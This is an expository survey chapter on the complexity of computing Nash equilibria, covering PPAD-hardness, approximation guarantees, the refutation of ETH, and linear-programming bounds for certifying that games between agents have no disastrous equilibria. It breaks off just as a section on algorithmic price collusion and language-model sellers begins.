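The walk took four steps here, but in some games it takes exponentially many (Rubinstein, 2016, *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*).

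### The End-of-Line problem

Each point on a Lemke-Howson path has at most two neighbours, and a short calculation finds them, even if the whole path is too long to follow. The End-of-Line problem has the same structure but doesn't involve a game. Its input is two circuits, S and P, that each take a string of m bits and output another. S outputs a candidate successor, and P outputs a candidate predecessor. An arrow leads from x to a different string y if S(x) = y and P(y) = x. Every string has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the arrows form separate lines and loops. The all-zero string starts a line, and the task is to find any other endpoint of a line.

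With three bits, the arrows might form the lines 000 → 101 → 011 and 110 → 001. Then 011, 110 and 001 are all correct answers. With 100 bits, the circuits could still be small, but a line could contain up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) strings. The line must have a second end, but following it there could take longer than the age of the universe.

PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to End-of-Line. The Lemke-Howson path puts two-player Nash equilibrium in this class. Proving the problem complete requires the reverse reduction, which turns every End-of-Line instance into a game whose equilibria reveal an end of a line. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou found such a reduction, and Chen, Deng and Teng found one that uses only two players.

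The construction first turns the lines into a continuous function f from a many-dimensional cube to itself. Near a line, f moves points along it, and elsewhere it moves them in a default direction. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that f leaves at least one point fixed, and the construction ensures that any such point is near an end of a line.

Next, the fixed point has to become an equilibrium. Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, use a standard device called an imitation game. One player picks x and the other picks y, with payoffs

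−‖x − y‖² and −‖y − f(x)‖².

The first player does best by setting x equal to y, and the second by setting y equal to f(x), so their choices form a Nash equilibrium only where x = y = f(x).

A finite payoff table has to represent the coordinates of x and y as probabilities and implement the arithmetic in f through the players' incentives. Suppose that players X, Z and W each choose 0 or 1, and we want Z to choose 1 with the same probability as X. We can give W a point for choosing 0 when X chooses 1, or for choosing 1 when Z chooses 1, and give Z a point for choosing the opposite of W.

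In every equilibrium, Z and X choose 1 with equal probability. If Z chose 1 more often than X, W would always choose 1, and Z would then always choose 0. If Z chose 1 less often than X, W would always choose 0, and Z would then always choose 1. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

Similar gadgets can add, subtract and compare. Chen, Deng and Teng's proof combines these operations into a generalized circuit. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) defines this as a set of variables between 0 and 1 linked by gates whose constraints hold to within an error ε. The gates can form loops, unlike those in an ordinary circuit. For example, a NOT gate that takes its own output as input has no true-or-false solution, but the value 1/2 satisfies it.

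Two players can replace the small players, with each acting for half of them. Each action consists of a small player and a choice for that player. Extra payoffs make each of the two spread its probability about evenly over the small players it represents.

The result also covers approximate equilibria if the permitted error shrinks at least as fast as some fixed power of 1/N, where N is the number of actions. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding such equilibria could therefore be used to solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time.

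### Evidence that PPAD is hard

A proof that some problem in PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithm would also show that P differs from NP, so the evidence that no such algorithm exists has to be indirect. One piece of evidence is that algorithms that can run the two circuits but cannot examine how they work need exponentially many evaluations in the worst case. An algorithm that uses the circuits' design might be faster.

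Cryptography provides evidence against that possibility. One calculation used in cryptography squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a large number M, and repeats these steps on the result a huge number of times. Cryptographers assume that without knowing M's factors, nobody can reach the final value much faster than by doing all the squarings in order. The successive values form a line with a known start and an end that is hard to reach.

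Researchers make an end recognisable by attaching short proofs that a given value belongs at a given position. A solver must then find either the last value or a false proof that passes the check, and researchers also assume that such false proofs are hard to find. This search problem reduces to End-of-Line, so a fast algorithm for Nash equilibria would break at least one of the two assumptions.

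*No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) lists many other arguments for the same conclusion. The earliest it lists, from 2015, assumed that programmers can scramble a program so thoroughly that it reveals nothing beyond what it computes. Later ones use more established assumptions, including the hardness of Learning with Errors, a problem about noisy linear equations. In 2026 Choudhuri based PPAD's hardness on that of the Short Integer Solution problem, which concerns lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

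Several of these results concern average-case hardness, so they give a way to generate hard games at random, not just a proof that some exist. But these games encode cryptographic computations, and a game built from two firms' negotiating options is unlikely to do that. The results are good reason to doubt that a fast algorithm works for every table, though they are only weak evidence that any particular table is hard to solve.

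### Sampling an approximate equilibrium

An analyst might settle for an ε-equilibrium. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed that there is always one simple enough to find by a restricted search.

Take an exact equilibrium (x, y) of an N-by-N game. Draw k actions independently from x and k from y, and let x̂ and ŷ be the strategies that choose uniformly from these two lists. For any fixed row, the payoff against ŷ is an average of k independent draws whose expected value is the row's payoff against y. By Hoeffding's inequality, this average is off by more than ε/2 with probability at most

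2e^(−kε²/2).

The same holds for each column against x̂. There are 2N rows and columns altogether, so the chance that any of them is off by more than ε/2 is at most 4N·e^(−kε²/2). This is below 1 if

k > 2 ln(4N)/ε².

So at least one pair of lists has every payoff within ε/2 of its equilibrium value. Let v be the row player's payoff in the exact equilibrium. Every row in x̂ is also in x, so its payoff is v against y and at least v − ε/2 against ŷ. No row has a payoff above v + ε/2 against ŷ, so the row player can gain at most ε by switching rows. The same argument works for the column player.

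The algorithm doesn't know x or y, so it can't draw these samples. It has to try all pairs of lists of length k, of which there are at most N^(2k). Its running time is therefore

N^(O(log N/ε²)).

For fixed ε, computer scientists call this running time quasi-polynomial, because the exponent grows only logarithmically with N. It is much better than exponential time for large enough tables, but it is of little practical use. With 1,000 actions and ε = 0.1, the formula requires 1,659 draws for each player, which is more than the number of actions, and support enumeration would have fewer cases to try.

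### What polynomial time can guarantee

A very short algorithm by Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou guarantees ε = 1/2. It starts with any row, finds the column player's best reply to that row, and then finds the row player's best reply to that column. The row player plays each of the two rows half the time, and the column player always plays the column. The row player's regret is at most 1/2 because it plays a best reply half the time and loses at most 1 otherwise. The column player's regret is also at most 1/2 because its column is a best reply to the first row, which the row player plays half the time.

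If the supplier starts with Flexible in the negotiation, the buyer's best reply is to haggle, and the supplier's best reply to haggling is Low. The supplier therefore mixes Flexible and Low equally, while the buyer haggles. The supplier expects 3.5 but could get 4 by always playing Low, and the buyer can't gain by switching. On a payoff scale of 6, the supplier's possible gain of 0.5 is an error of about 0.083, far smaller than the guarantee allows.

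Later algorithms lowered the guarantee to 0.382, 0.364 and, with Tsaknakis and Spirakis, 0.3393. That record stood for fifteen years, until Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis reached 1/3. In October 2026, shortly after Gondauri reported a guarantee 7.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵ below 1/3, *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) lowered it to about 0.30954. Li and Li wanted a more substantial improvement than Gondauri's, and used OpenAI's Codex, which proposed and refined candidate algorithms and developed the proof. Most of these figures leave out an extra error that can be made as small as desired by running the algorithm for longer.

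Their algorithm starts with Tsaknakis and Spirakis's method, which repeatedly adjusts both strategies to lower the larger of the two players' regrets and stops when no small adjustment helps. The resulting profile may still have a large regret, so the algorithm needs other candidates.

A linear program used to find an improvement has a dual solution, which assigns weights to the deviations that prevent one. When scaled to add up to 1, the weights on a player's actions form a mixed strategy, called a dual strategy. The algorithm uses these dual strategies as follows.

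1. It fixes one player's dual strategy from the first stage and uses a linear program to choose the other player's strategy so that the larger regret is as small as possible. Doing this for each player gives two candidates and two new dual strategies.
2. It repeats the step with the new dual strategies, which gives two more candidates.
3. It mixes each player's strategy from the first stage with that player's dual strategy, and looks for the two mixing proportions that give the smallest regret. This gives a fifth candidate.
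4. It returns the best of the five.

The proof assumes that all five candidates have a regret above some threshold. Each linear program then implies inequalities between the payoffs of the strategies involved. Li and Li reduce these to a fixed set of inequalities in a few numbers, however large the table is, and prove that they have no solution once the threshold exceeds 0.30954. Better analysis of the two previous best algorithms could not have reached this figure, because on some games they do no better than their existing guarantees.

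### Why smaller errors are expensive

The most useful lower bounds assume PPAD-ETH, a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD. Under this hypothesis, solving End-of-Line takes about 2ⁿ steps, where n is the length of the two circuits' description, though the exponent may be smaller than n by a polylogarithmic factor (a power of log n).

Rubinstein converts an End-of-Line instance of length n into a two-player game with roughly N = 2^√n actions per player. For some small constant ε, any ε-equilibrium of this game gives a solution to the instance. Solving the instance is assumed to take 2ⁿ steps, which is about N^(log₂N) because log₂N is about √n. Finding an ε-equilibrium must therefore take nearly that long, which is quasi-polynomial in N and closely matches the running time of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's search.

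This is also roughly the strongest bound we can expect, because if finding an ε-equilibrium for constant ε were PPAD-complete, the search would solve End-of-Line in quasi-polynomial time, which would contradict PPAD-ETH.

The refutations of the original Exponential Time Hypothesis that OpenAI and Anthropic's model Claude published in 2026 do not carry over to PPAD-ETH. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the new algorithms save only polylogarithmic factors in the exponent, which PPAD-ETH already allows. A much larger saving would contradict PPAD-ETH, because an End-of-Line instance can be written as a logical formula of nearly the same length.

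Rubinstein's proof is long partly because no PPAD counterpart was known for the PCP theorem, a central result about NP. The PCP theorem implies that satisfying nearly all of a formula's constraints can be as hard as satisfying all of them. In his 2017 summary, *Settling the Complexity of Computing Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, Rubinstein called proving such a theorem for PPAD an important open problem.

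In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that, for some positive constants ε and δ, it is PPAD-hard to find values for a generalized circuit that satisfy all but a fraction δ of the gates to within ε. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos give a polynomial-time algorithm for every δ above 1/5, so the problem is not PPAD-hard for those δ unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

Researchers had already derived several results by assuming the theorem was true. For instance, *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) used it to show that allowing a constant error does not make equilibria easy to compute in a market where people use artificial money to buy chances of receiving goods.

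In *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, Golowich (2026) studied errors that shrink as the table grows, though more slowly than 1/√N. Assuming PPAD-ETH and the PCP conjecture for PPAD, he proved that the running time must then be close to N^(log N/ε²), so no algorithm can improve much on Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's search. Halving the error roughly quadruples the exponent. Two weeks later, OpenAI published a proof of the PCP conjecture using a reduction that makes the instance only slightly longer, so PPAD-ETH alone is now enough.

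Polynomial-time algorithms can find an ε-Nash equilibrium of any two-player game for ε just above 0.3095. Under PPAD-ETH, no such algorithm exists for some much smaller constant ε. Nobody knows where between these two values the problem becomes hard.

With more players, finding even a very rough approximate equilibrium can be hard. Every strategy profile is a 1-equilibrium, and known polynomial-time algorithms guarantee an ε of 1 − 1/k for k players, or 0.9 for ten. Deng and colleagues prove that, for every constant ε below 1, there is a fixed number of players at which finding an ε-equilibrium takes nearly quasi-polynomial time, assuming PPAD-ETH.

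The construction starts from a game G that is hard to solve approximately and builds a larger game in which each player submits a sequence of joint actions of G. The rules filter the sequences over several rounds. Each round scores the joint actions by how well they do in G against the current mixture of submissions, and removes a fixed share of the total weight, mainly from low scorers. A player earns 1 if its sequence never loses weight and 0 otherwise.

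With enough rounds, the players' average payoff is close to 0 whatever they do. If the submissions don't reveal an approximate equilibrium of G, some sequence has the top score in every round, and a player who switched to it would almost certainly earn 1. Every player could then gain nearly 1, so any profile with a smaller error must reveal an approximate equilibrium of G.

Some games with many players are much easier. In an anonymous game, a player's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others choose each action, as with commuters choosing between roads. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (Liu, 2026) reports that with n players and a fixed number of actions, polynomial-time algorithms can reach an error of 1/n^a for any fixed a below 1. Liu proves that reaching an error of 1/n with three actions requires nearly quasi-polynomial time, again under PPAD-ETH.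 An analyst may therefore be able to compute a much better approximation for a thousand similar agents than for a dozen agents with arbitrary payoffs.

### What ε can hide

If both drivers in Chicken are certain to crash, each earns 0 but could earn 2 by yielding. The payoffs run from 0 to 7, so rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 makes this gain 2/7, or about 0.286. Because the gain is below 0.3095, crashing with certainty counts as a 0.3095-equilibrium, even though the drivers crash at most one time in nine in any exact equilibrium. Li and Li's algorithm may well find something better in such a small game, but its guarantee does not exclude the certain crash.

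Making the crash worse doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a crash gives each driver a payoff of −100, so that payoffs run from −100 to 7. In the exact mixed equilibrium, each driver dares with probability 1/103, and they crash about once in 10,600 games. If each dares with probability 0.57 instead, the most a driver can gain by deviating is about 33, by always yielding. Divided by the payoff range of 107, that gain is 0.307, so this profile also meets the guarantee, even though the drivers crash in almost a third of games.

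The error is also an average over everything an agent does, so it can hide rare behaviour. If an agent takes some action with probability γ, and that action earns d less than the agent's best reply, the action adds γd to the agent's regret. As Liu points out, d can therefore be as large as ε/γ in an ε-equilibrium. With ε = 0.01, an agent could take the worst possible action for itself one time in a hundred, which matters if that action is a cyberattack or a broken contract.

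A stricter definition, the well-supported ε-equilibrium, requires every action an agent uses to earn within ε of its best reply. The sampling argument above produces equilibria of this kind, but these too can be far from every exact equilibrium. Suppose an agent earns 0.501 by reporting its costs honestly and 0.500 by lying, whatever the other agent does. In every exact equilibrium, it is always honest. In some well-supported 0.001-equilibria, it always lies, so the approximation can get the agent's behaviour completely wrong.

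In any one game, ε-equilibria approach the set of exact equilibria as ε shrinks to zero, but how small ε must be to get close depends on the game. With two players, an analyst can avoid this question by running the Lemke-Howson algorithm until it reaches an exact equilibrium, if the path is short enough. With three or more players, the exact probabilities may be irrational. Etessami and Yannakakis showed that finding a profile close to an exact equilibrium is then a different problem from finding a profile with small regret, and it appears to be harder.

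## Ruling out a disastrous equilibrium

In the negotiation between the supplier's and buyer's agents, the Lemke-Howson algorithm found two exact equilibria but missed the only one in which the talks can collapse. To support a safety claim, the analyst has to ask whether the game has any equilibrium with the bad property.

Gilboa and Zemel proved in 1989 that several questions of this kind are NP-hard, even for two-player games given as payoff tables. In *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (2002), Conitzer and Sandholm derived most of those results and some new ones from a single construction that turns a logical formula into a game.

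### A game with a hidden equilibrium

The formula has n variables and a list of clauses, and all the clauses must hold. Each clause is an "or" of literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. Both players have the same actions: one for each literal, one for each variable, one for each clause, and one more called Default. The table gives a player's own payoff.

| Own action | Other plays a literal | Other plays a variable or clause | Other plays Default |
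|---|---|---|---|
| **Literal** | 1, or −2 if the two literals contradict each other | −2 | −2 |
| **Variable** | 2, or 2 − n if the literal concerns this variable | −2 | −2 |
| **Clause** | 2, or 2 − n if the literal appears in this clause | −2 | −2 |
| **Default** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If both play Default, each gets 0 and would get −2 by switching to any other action. This equilibrium exists for every formula and is trivial to find.

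A different kind of equilibrium exists only if the formula is satisfiable. Take two variables, x and y, and the clauses "x or y", "x or not y" and "not x or y". Making both variables true satisfies all three. Suppose the other player plays the literals x and y half the time each. Then a player expects

- 1 from x or from y,
- −1/2 from "not x" or "not y",
- 1 from either variable, since (0 + 2)/2 = 1,
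- 0 from the clause "x or y" and 1 from each of the other two clauses, and
- 1 from Default.

No strategy gives a player more than 1, so both players mixing x and y evenly is an equilibrium. Adding the clause "not x or not y" makes the formula unsatisfiable. The new clause contains neither the literal x nor the literal y, so a player who chooses it gets 2, and the even mix is no longer an equilibrium.

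Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the game has no other equilibria. If neither player chooses Default, their payoffs add up to at most 2, and to less than 2 if either plays a variable or a clause. If either player sometimes played a variable or a clause, at least one of them would expect less than 1 when neither chooses Default, and would do better by switching to Default. So nobody plays variables or clauses in equilibrium, but the option to play them limits which literals can be played. If a player plays some variable's two literals less than 1/n of the time in total, the other player gains by switching to that variable. If the literals in use fail to satisfy some clause, the other player gains by switching to that clause. Any literals played in equilibrium must leave neither gain available, so they form a satisfying assignment.

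Suppose Default is the behaviour the developers intended, and the literals are harmful actions that pay off only when the two agents' choices fit together. A solver that returns the Default equilibrium has solved the game correctly and found no harm. But if the formula is satisfiable, the game also has a harmful equilibrium, which both agents prefer because it gives each of them a payoff of 1 instead of 0. The difficulty does not come from the size of the table, since a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses gives each player only 701 actions.

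### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

The same construction shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has

- an equilibrium that gives a particular player, or both players together, at least a given payoff,
- an equilibrium in which a player sometimes uses a particular action,
- an equilibrium in which a player never uses a particular action, or
- more than one equilibrium.

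Approximating the best equilibrium payoff is no easier than computing it exactly, because in these games it is either 1 or 0 for each player. Counting the equilibria is at least as hard as counting a formula's satisfying assignments, because each game has one equilibrium for each satisfying assignment, plus Default.

The safety claim "no equilibrium uses the harmful actions" is true exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so certifying it is coNP-hard. One harmful equilibrium is enough to refute the claim, but unless NP equals coNP, some safe games have no short proof that they are safe. An AI with unlimited computing power could determine that such a game was safe and still be unable to write a proof short enough for people to check.

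These are worst-case results, and small tables are manageable. With ten actions per player, there are 184,755 pairs of equal-sized supports, and a computer can find every equilibrium of a generic game by trying them all. With thirty actions each, there are about 10¹⁷ pairs.

### Approximate equilibria with a given property

Allowing a small error changes the problem. Suppose both players mix evenly over the literals of an assignment that fails some clause. The best deviation gains 1, but with at least four variables the payoffs span a range of n. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gain is only 1/n, so these strategies form a 1/n-equilibrium. For any fixed ε, every large enough game of this type therefore has a harmful ε-equilibrium, whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

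Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's search can also look for an ε-equilibrium with high total payoff, because the strategies it tries nearly reproduce both the payoffs and the incentives of the exact equilibria. The search takes quasi-polynomial time, so if the problem were NP-hard, every problem in NP would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm. Researchers therefore needed an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP to show that polynomial time is not enough.

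Early results assumed that a small hidden clique, a group of nodes all linked to one another, is hard to find in a random network. Braverman, Ko and Weinstein (2014) instead used satisfiability, proving in *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium...* that a polynomial-time algorithm for finding an ε-equilibrium with good total payoff would solve satisfiability in about 2^√n steps.

The proof uses a game in which a referee, Arthur, questions two cooperating players, both called Merlin. In outline, we divide the formula's variables into about √n groups of about √n each. Arthur picks a group at random for each Merlin, without telling either what he asked the other. Each Merlin replies with values for all the variables in its group, and Arthur checks the replies against any constraints that link the two groups. There are about n pairs of groups, so a typical pair has about one constraint to check.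 The PCP theorem allows the proof to assume that either the formula is satisfiable or every assignment violates a constant fraction of the constraints. The Merlins can always win in the first case, but in the second they sometimes lose, whatever strategy they use.

An ordinary two-player game can imitate this one. Each player acts as a Merlin, and each action specifies a question and an answer. The players might concentrate on questions they can answer safely, so the construction adds a zero-sum side game that punishes a player for favouring some questions over others. A group of √n variables has 2^√n possible answers, so the table has roughly that many actions.

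Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2016), in *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, designed a side game that keeps the questions much closer to equally likely. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, their result holds for every ε below 1/8, whereas Braverman and colleagues' holds only for some very small ε. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, they proved that, for an N-by-N table, finding an ε-equilibrium whose total payoff is within 0.002 of the best that any ε-equilibrium achieves takes about N^(log N) steps, apart from factors of log log N in the exponent.

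They then extended the bound to properties that are closer to safety questions. It applies to deciding whether a game has

- an ε-equilibrium that gives one player, or both together, no more than a given payoff,
- an ε-equilibrium in which one player uses only actions from a given set, or
- two ε-equilibria that differ by at least a given amount.

Answering the last of these would show whether a forecast is even roughly unique. A similar bound applies to well-supported ε-equilibria in which a player uses all the actions on a given list.

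Rubinstein showed that, if PPAD-ETH holds, finding any ε-equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time for some tiny ε. Finding one with a special property is then at least as slow. The bound for ε up to 1/8 adds to this result because it covers errors far larger than any for which finding an arbitrary ε-equilibrium is known to be hard.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the assumption that 3-SAT, which is satisfiability with three literals per clause, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later with an independent proof. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, and the result has a machine-checked proof in Lean. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments, and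 their running time is

2^(O(n · log log n / √log n)).

The saving is real but grows extremely slowly. If the constant hidden in the O were 1 and the logarithms were in base 2, the exponent would not fall below n until the formula had more than 65,536 variables. With 2⁶⁴ variables, it would still be three quarters of n. The actual algorithm saves nothing on any formula that could fit in a computer. The faster version, in an appendix to OpenAI's paper, is an exhaustive search below Szeider's threshold of 2^131071 variables and clauses. For the version in the main text, the threshold is 2^(10¹⁰) variables.

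Simpler proofs soon followed. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports an 18-page, self-contained proof by Mazor and Pass, who used ChatGPT extensively to explore possible constructions.

The assumption behind the published lower bounds for approximate equilibria has therefore failed, but a slightly weaker one can replace it. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) recommend returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. They prove it equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−δ)) steps for any constant δ > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict this, because they divide the exponent n by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n, even n^0.01.

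This assumption is strong enough for the equilibrium problems. Let s be the number of variables plus clauses in a formula. The constructions above produce a game with

N = 2^(s^(1/2 + o(1)))

actions, where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as s grows. Suppose an algorithm could answer the equilibrium question in N^c steps for some constant c. Building the game and running the algorithm would then solve 3-SAT in

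2^(c · s^(1/2 + o(1)))

steps, which is less than 2^(s^0.51) for large formulas. The Satisfiability Hypothesis forbids this, so the equilibrium question still has no polynomial-time algorithm.

The hypothesis also rules out many slower algorithms. An algorithm that took N^((log N)^(1−δ)) steps would solve 3-SAT in 2^(s^(1 − δ/2 + o(1))) steps, which is again too fast. The refutation therefore weakens the old bound only by an arbitrarily small constant in the exponent of log N. Manurangsi revised *Almost-Polynomial Ratio Almost-ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph* (2016) after the refutation, and fixed a closely related result about networks in the same way. Brunner and colleagues prove a general theorem that covers all reductions of this kind.

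The Satisfiability Hypothesis could also be false, and Brunner and colleagues list weaker assumptions to fall back on. But the argument against polynomial time doesn't need the full hypothesis. Even if someone solved 3-SAT in 2^(n^0.9) steps, a polynomial-time algorithm for these equilibrium questions would still be a far greater advance, because it would reduce the exponent for 3-SAT to about √n. The results for exact equilibria assume only that P differs from NP.

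### A bound that covers every equilibrium

An analyst who can't search all the Nash equilibria can search a larger set that is easier to handle. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, so if no correlated equilibrium produces a disaster more than 20% of the time, no Nash equilibrium does either. For a game in table form, linear programming finds the worst correlated equilibrium. Let p(s) be the probability of joint action s, and let B be the set of disastrous joint actions. The program is

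maximise Σ p(s) over all s in B, subject to

Σ p(s) · [uᵢ(a′, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)] ≤ 0, summed over all s with sᵢ = a,

for every player i and every pair of actions a and a′, where the probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. Each inequality states that player i does not gain by playing a′ whenever the mediator recommends a. With two players and 100 actions each, there are 10,000 probabilities and 19,800 inequalities of this kind, which is well within reach of ordinary software.

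In Chicken, let x be the probability that both drivers dare and crash, r the probability that only Row dares, c the probability that only Column dares, and y the probability that both yield. The program has four inequalities:

- Row obeys "dare" if 7r ≥ 2x + 6r, or r ≥ 2x.
- Column obeys "dare" if c ≥ 2x.
- Row obeys "yield" if 2c ≥ y.
- Column obeys "yield" if 2r ≥ y.

Since x + r + c + y = 1, the conditions on daring give 5x ≤ x + r + c ≤ 1, so x is at most 1/5. A mediator can reach this limit by choosing a crash with probability 1/5 and, with probability 2/5 each, the two outcomes in which exactly one player dares.

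In a Nash equilibrium, the drivers also choose independently. If both sometimes dare, with probabilities p and q, then r ≥ 2x becomes p(1 − q) ≥ 2pq, so q is at most 1/3. By the same argument, p is at most 1/3, so the probability of a crash is at most 1/9, which is its value in the mixed equilibrium. The linear program gives 1/5 because it cannot express this independence.

The same program can cover approximate equilibria. If each driver will tolerate a loss of up to ε per game, in the original payoffs, the conditions on daring relax to r ≥ 2x − ε and c ≥ 2x − ε. Adding them gives 4x − r − c ≤ 2ε, and because r + c is at most 1 − x,

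x ≤ (1 + 2ε)/5.

The bound is exact for every ε up to 2, with r = c = (2 − ε)/5 and y = 0. This game is also small enough to work out the worst ε-Nash equilibrium by hand. Each driver dares with probability p = (1 + √(1 + 12ε))/6, so the crash probability is p².

| Tolerance in original payoffs | Tolerance on a 0–1 scale | Worst Nash crash probability | Linear-programming bound |
|---|---|---|---|
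| **0** | 0 | 0.111 | 0.200 |
| **0.07** | 0.01 | 0.154 | 0.228 |
| **0.7** | 0.1 | 0.459 | 0.480 |
| **2** | 0.286 | 1 | 1 |

As the tolerance grows, it soon matters more than the choice of equilibrium concept. Allowing an error of a tenth of the payoff range raises the highest crash probability among Nash equilibria from 11% to 46%. At that tolerance, moving from Nash to correlated equilibria adds only two percentage points.

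A bound from linear programming comes with a short proof. In Chicken, anyone can add the two conditions on daring and confirm that 5x ≤ 1 without trusting the solver. In general, the dual program gives the weights for adding the inequalities. These short proofs don't contradict the coNP-hardness of certifying safety, because many safe games have no useful bound of this type.

The linear program's bound can be far too pessimistic about Nash equilibria. Take the version of Chicken where a crash gives each driver −100. Let x be the probability of a crash and r the probability that a given driver dares while the other yields. A driver told to dare will obey only if r ≥ 102x, which limits the crash probability to 1/205. The worst Nash equilibrium has one crash in about 10,600 games, so the bound overstates the risk by a factor of about 52. This factor grows as the crash gets worse.

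The linear program can fail completely on Conitzer and Sandholm's games. Suppose every clause contains three different variables. A mediator picks a literal at random and recommends it to one player. It recommends the same literal to the other player with probability 1/n, and otherwise a random literal of a different variable. The recommendations never contradict each other, so both players get 1 by obeying. A player told to play x knows that the other's literal concerns any given variable with probability 1/n, so switching to a variable also yields 1. The other's literal belongs to any given clause with probability at least 1/n, even if the clause contains "not x", because the clause's other two variables each contribute 1/(2n). Switching to a clause therefore yields at most 1.

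This is a correlated equilibrium whether or not the formula is satisfiable. So the linear program always reports that the players might use the literals all the time, even when the formula is unsatisfiable and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to play Default. A low bound is strong evidence of safety, but a high one may only mean that a mediator could arrange an outcome that independent players could not.

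*On the Value of Correlation* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2012) defines the mediation value as the highest total payoff in any correlated equilibrium divided by the highest in any Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, it is 10.5 divided by 9.33, or 1.125. A mediator can raise the drivers' joint payoff by only an eighth but the crash probability by four fifths. The mediation value is therefore a poor guide to how loose a bound on disasters will be.

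Whether the looseness matters also depends on the agents. If they can see a common signal or share a history of learning, correlated play may be realistic, and the larger number is the relevant one.

### Game trees

The linear program has one probability for each joint outcome in the table. For a game tree, each outcome is a combination of the players' complete plans, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. Sequence weights avoid this growth in poker because each player's strategy is separate. A mediator has to coordinate the players' plans, and in general no similarly compact description of that coordination is known.

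Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, studied the problem of deciding whether some equilibrium of a game tree has a total payoff above a given threshold. The answer depends on when the mediator speaks. In a correlated equilibrium of the table, the mediator gives each player a complete plan at the start. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, it reveals each recommended move only when the player has to make it. In the coarse version of the first type, players must decide whether to obey before hearing their plans.

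| Type of equilibrium | Two players, no chance moves | Any number of players, chance moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | NP-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |
| **Correlated, complete plans** | NP-hard | PSPACE-hard |
| **Extensive-form correlated** | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| **Coarse correlated, complete plans** | Polynomial time | NP-complete |

The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It lies between NP and PSPACE. Finding the best correlated equilibrium is easier than finding the best Nash equilibrium in a payoff table, but in large game trees with complete plans it is harder, unless ∃ℝ equals PSPACE.

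To prove this, Cheval and colleagues use chance moves to construct trees of modest size in which every optimal correlated equilibrium mixes exponentially many combinations of plans. An earlier version of the paper claimed the same result without chance moves, but they found a gap in that argument and withdrew the claim.

The threshold is on total payoff, but the hardness result also applies to disasters. We can shift the payoffs so that none is negative, then add a lottery at each end of the tree in which the chance of a disaster is proportional to the players' total payoff there. The lottery doesn't affect anyone's payoff, so the equilibria stay the same, and finding the one with the highest probability of disaster is as hard as finding the one with the highest total payoff.

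An analyst can still get a valid bound by enlarging the set of equilibria again. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium with complete plans. Each of those corresponds to an extensive-form correlated equilibrium with the same outcomes, because a player who learns its recommendations later has fewer opportunities to exploit them. With two players and no chance moves, the analyst can maximise the probability of disaster over the extensive-form correlated equilibria in polynomial time, and this maximum is also an upper bound for the other two types. Farina and Sandholm extended the polynomial-time result to some games with chance moves, including all those in which both players see every chance outcome.

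For other trees, a solver may have to stop before it finds the worst equilibrium. The most harmful one it has found gives only a lower bound on the maximum harm, whereas a safety claim needs an upper bound, for example from a feasible solution to the dual program. Celli and colleagues proved that in games with chance moves, no polynomial-time method can even get arbitrarily close to the best total payoff of a coarse correlated equilibrium unless P equals NP.

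## Pricing agents that keep prices high

Firms that agree to keep prices high break the law in many countries. Pricing programs may reach similarly high prices without any agreement. To study this, economists let programs compete in a simulated market simple enough that they can compute its equilibrium, then compare the programs' prices with the equilibrium prices.

In 2020, Calvano and three colleagues ran the best-known early experiment. Their sellers used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run payoff from each price, usually charges the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. The sellers learned to charge more than the equilibrium price and to answer a rival's price cut with several periods of lower prices. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) cites two replies. Den Boer and colleagues found too little evidence that such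 programs systematically learn to collude, and Abada and Lambin showed that similar prices can result from poor exploration. Q-learning also needs long and costly training, so it was doubtful that firms would use it.

Some evidence comes from real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews research which found that, where two German petrol stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did.

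### Language-model sellers

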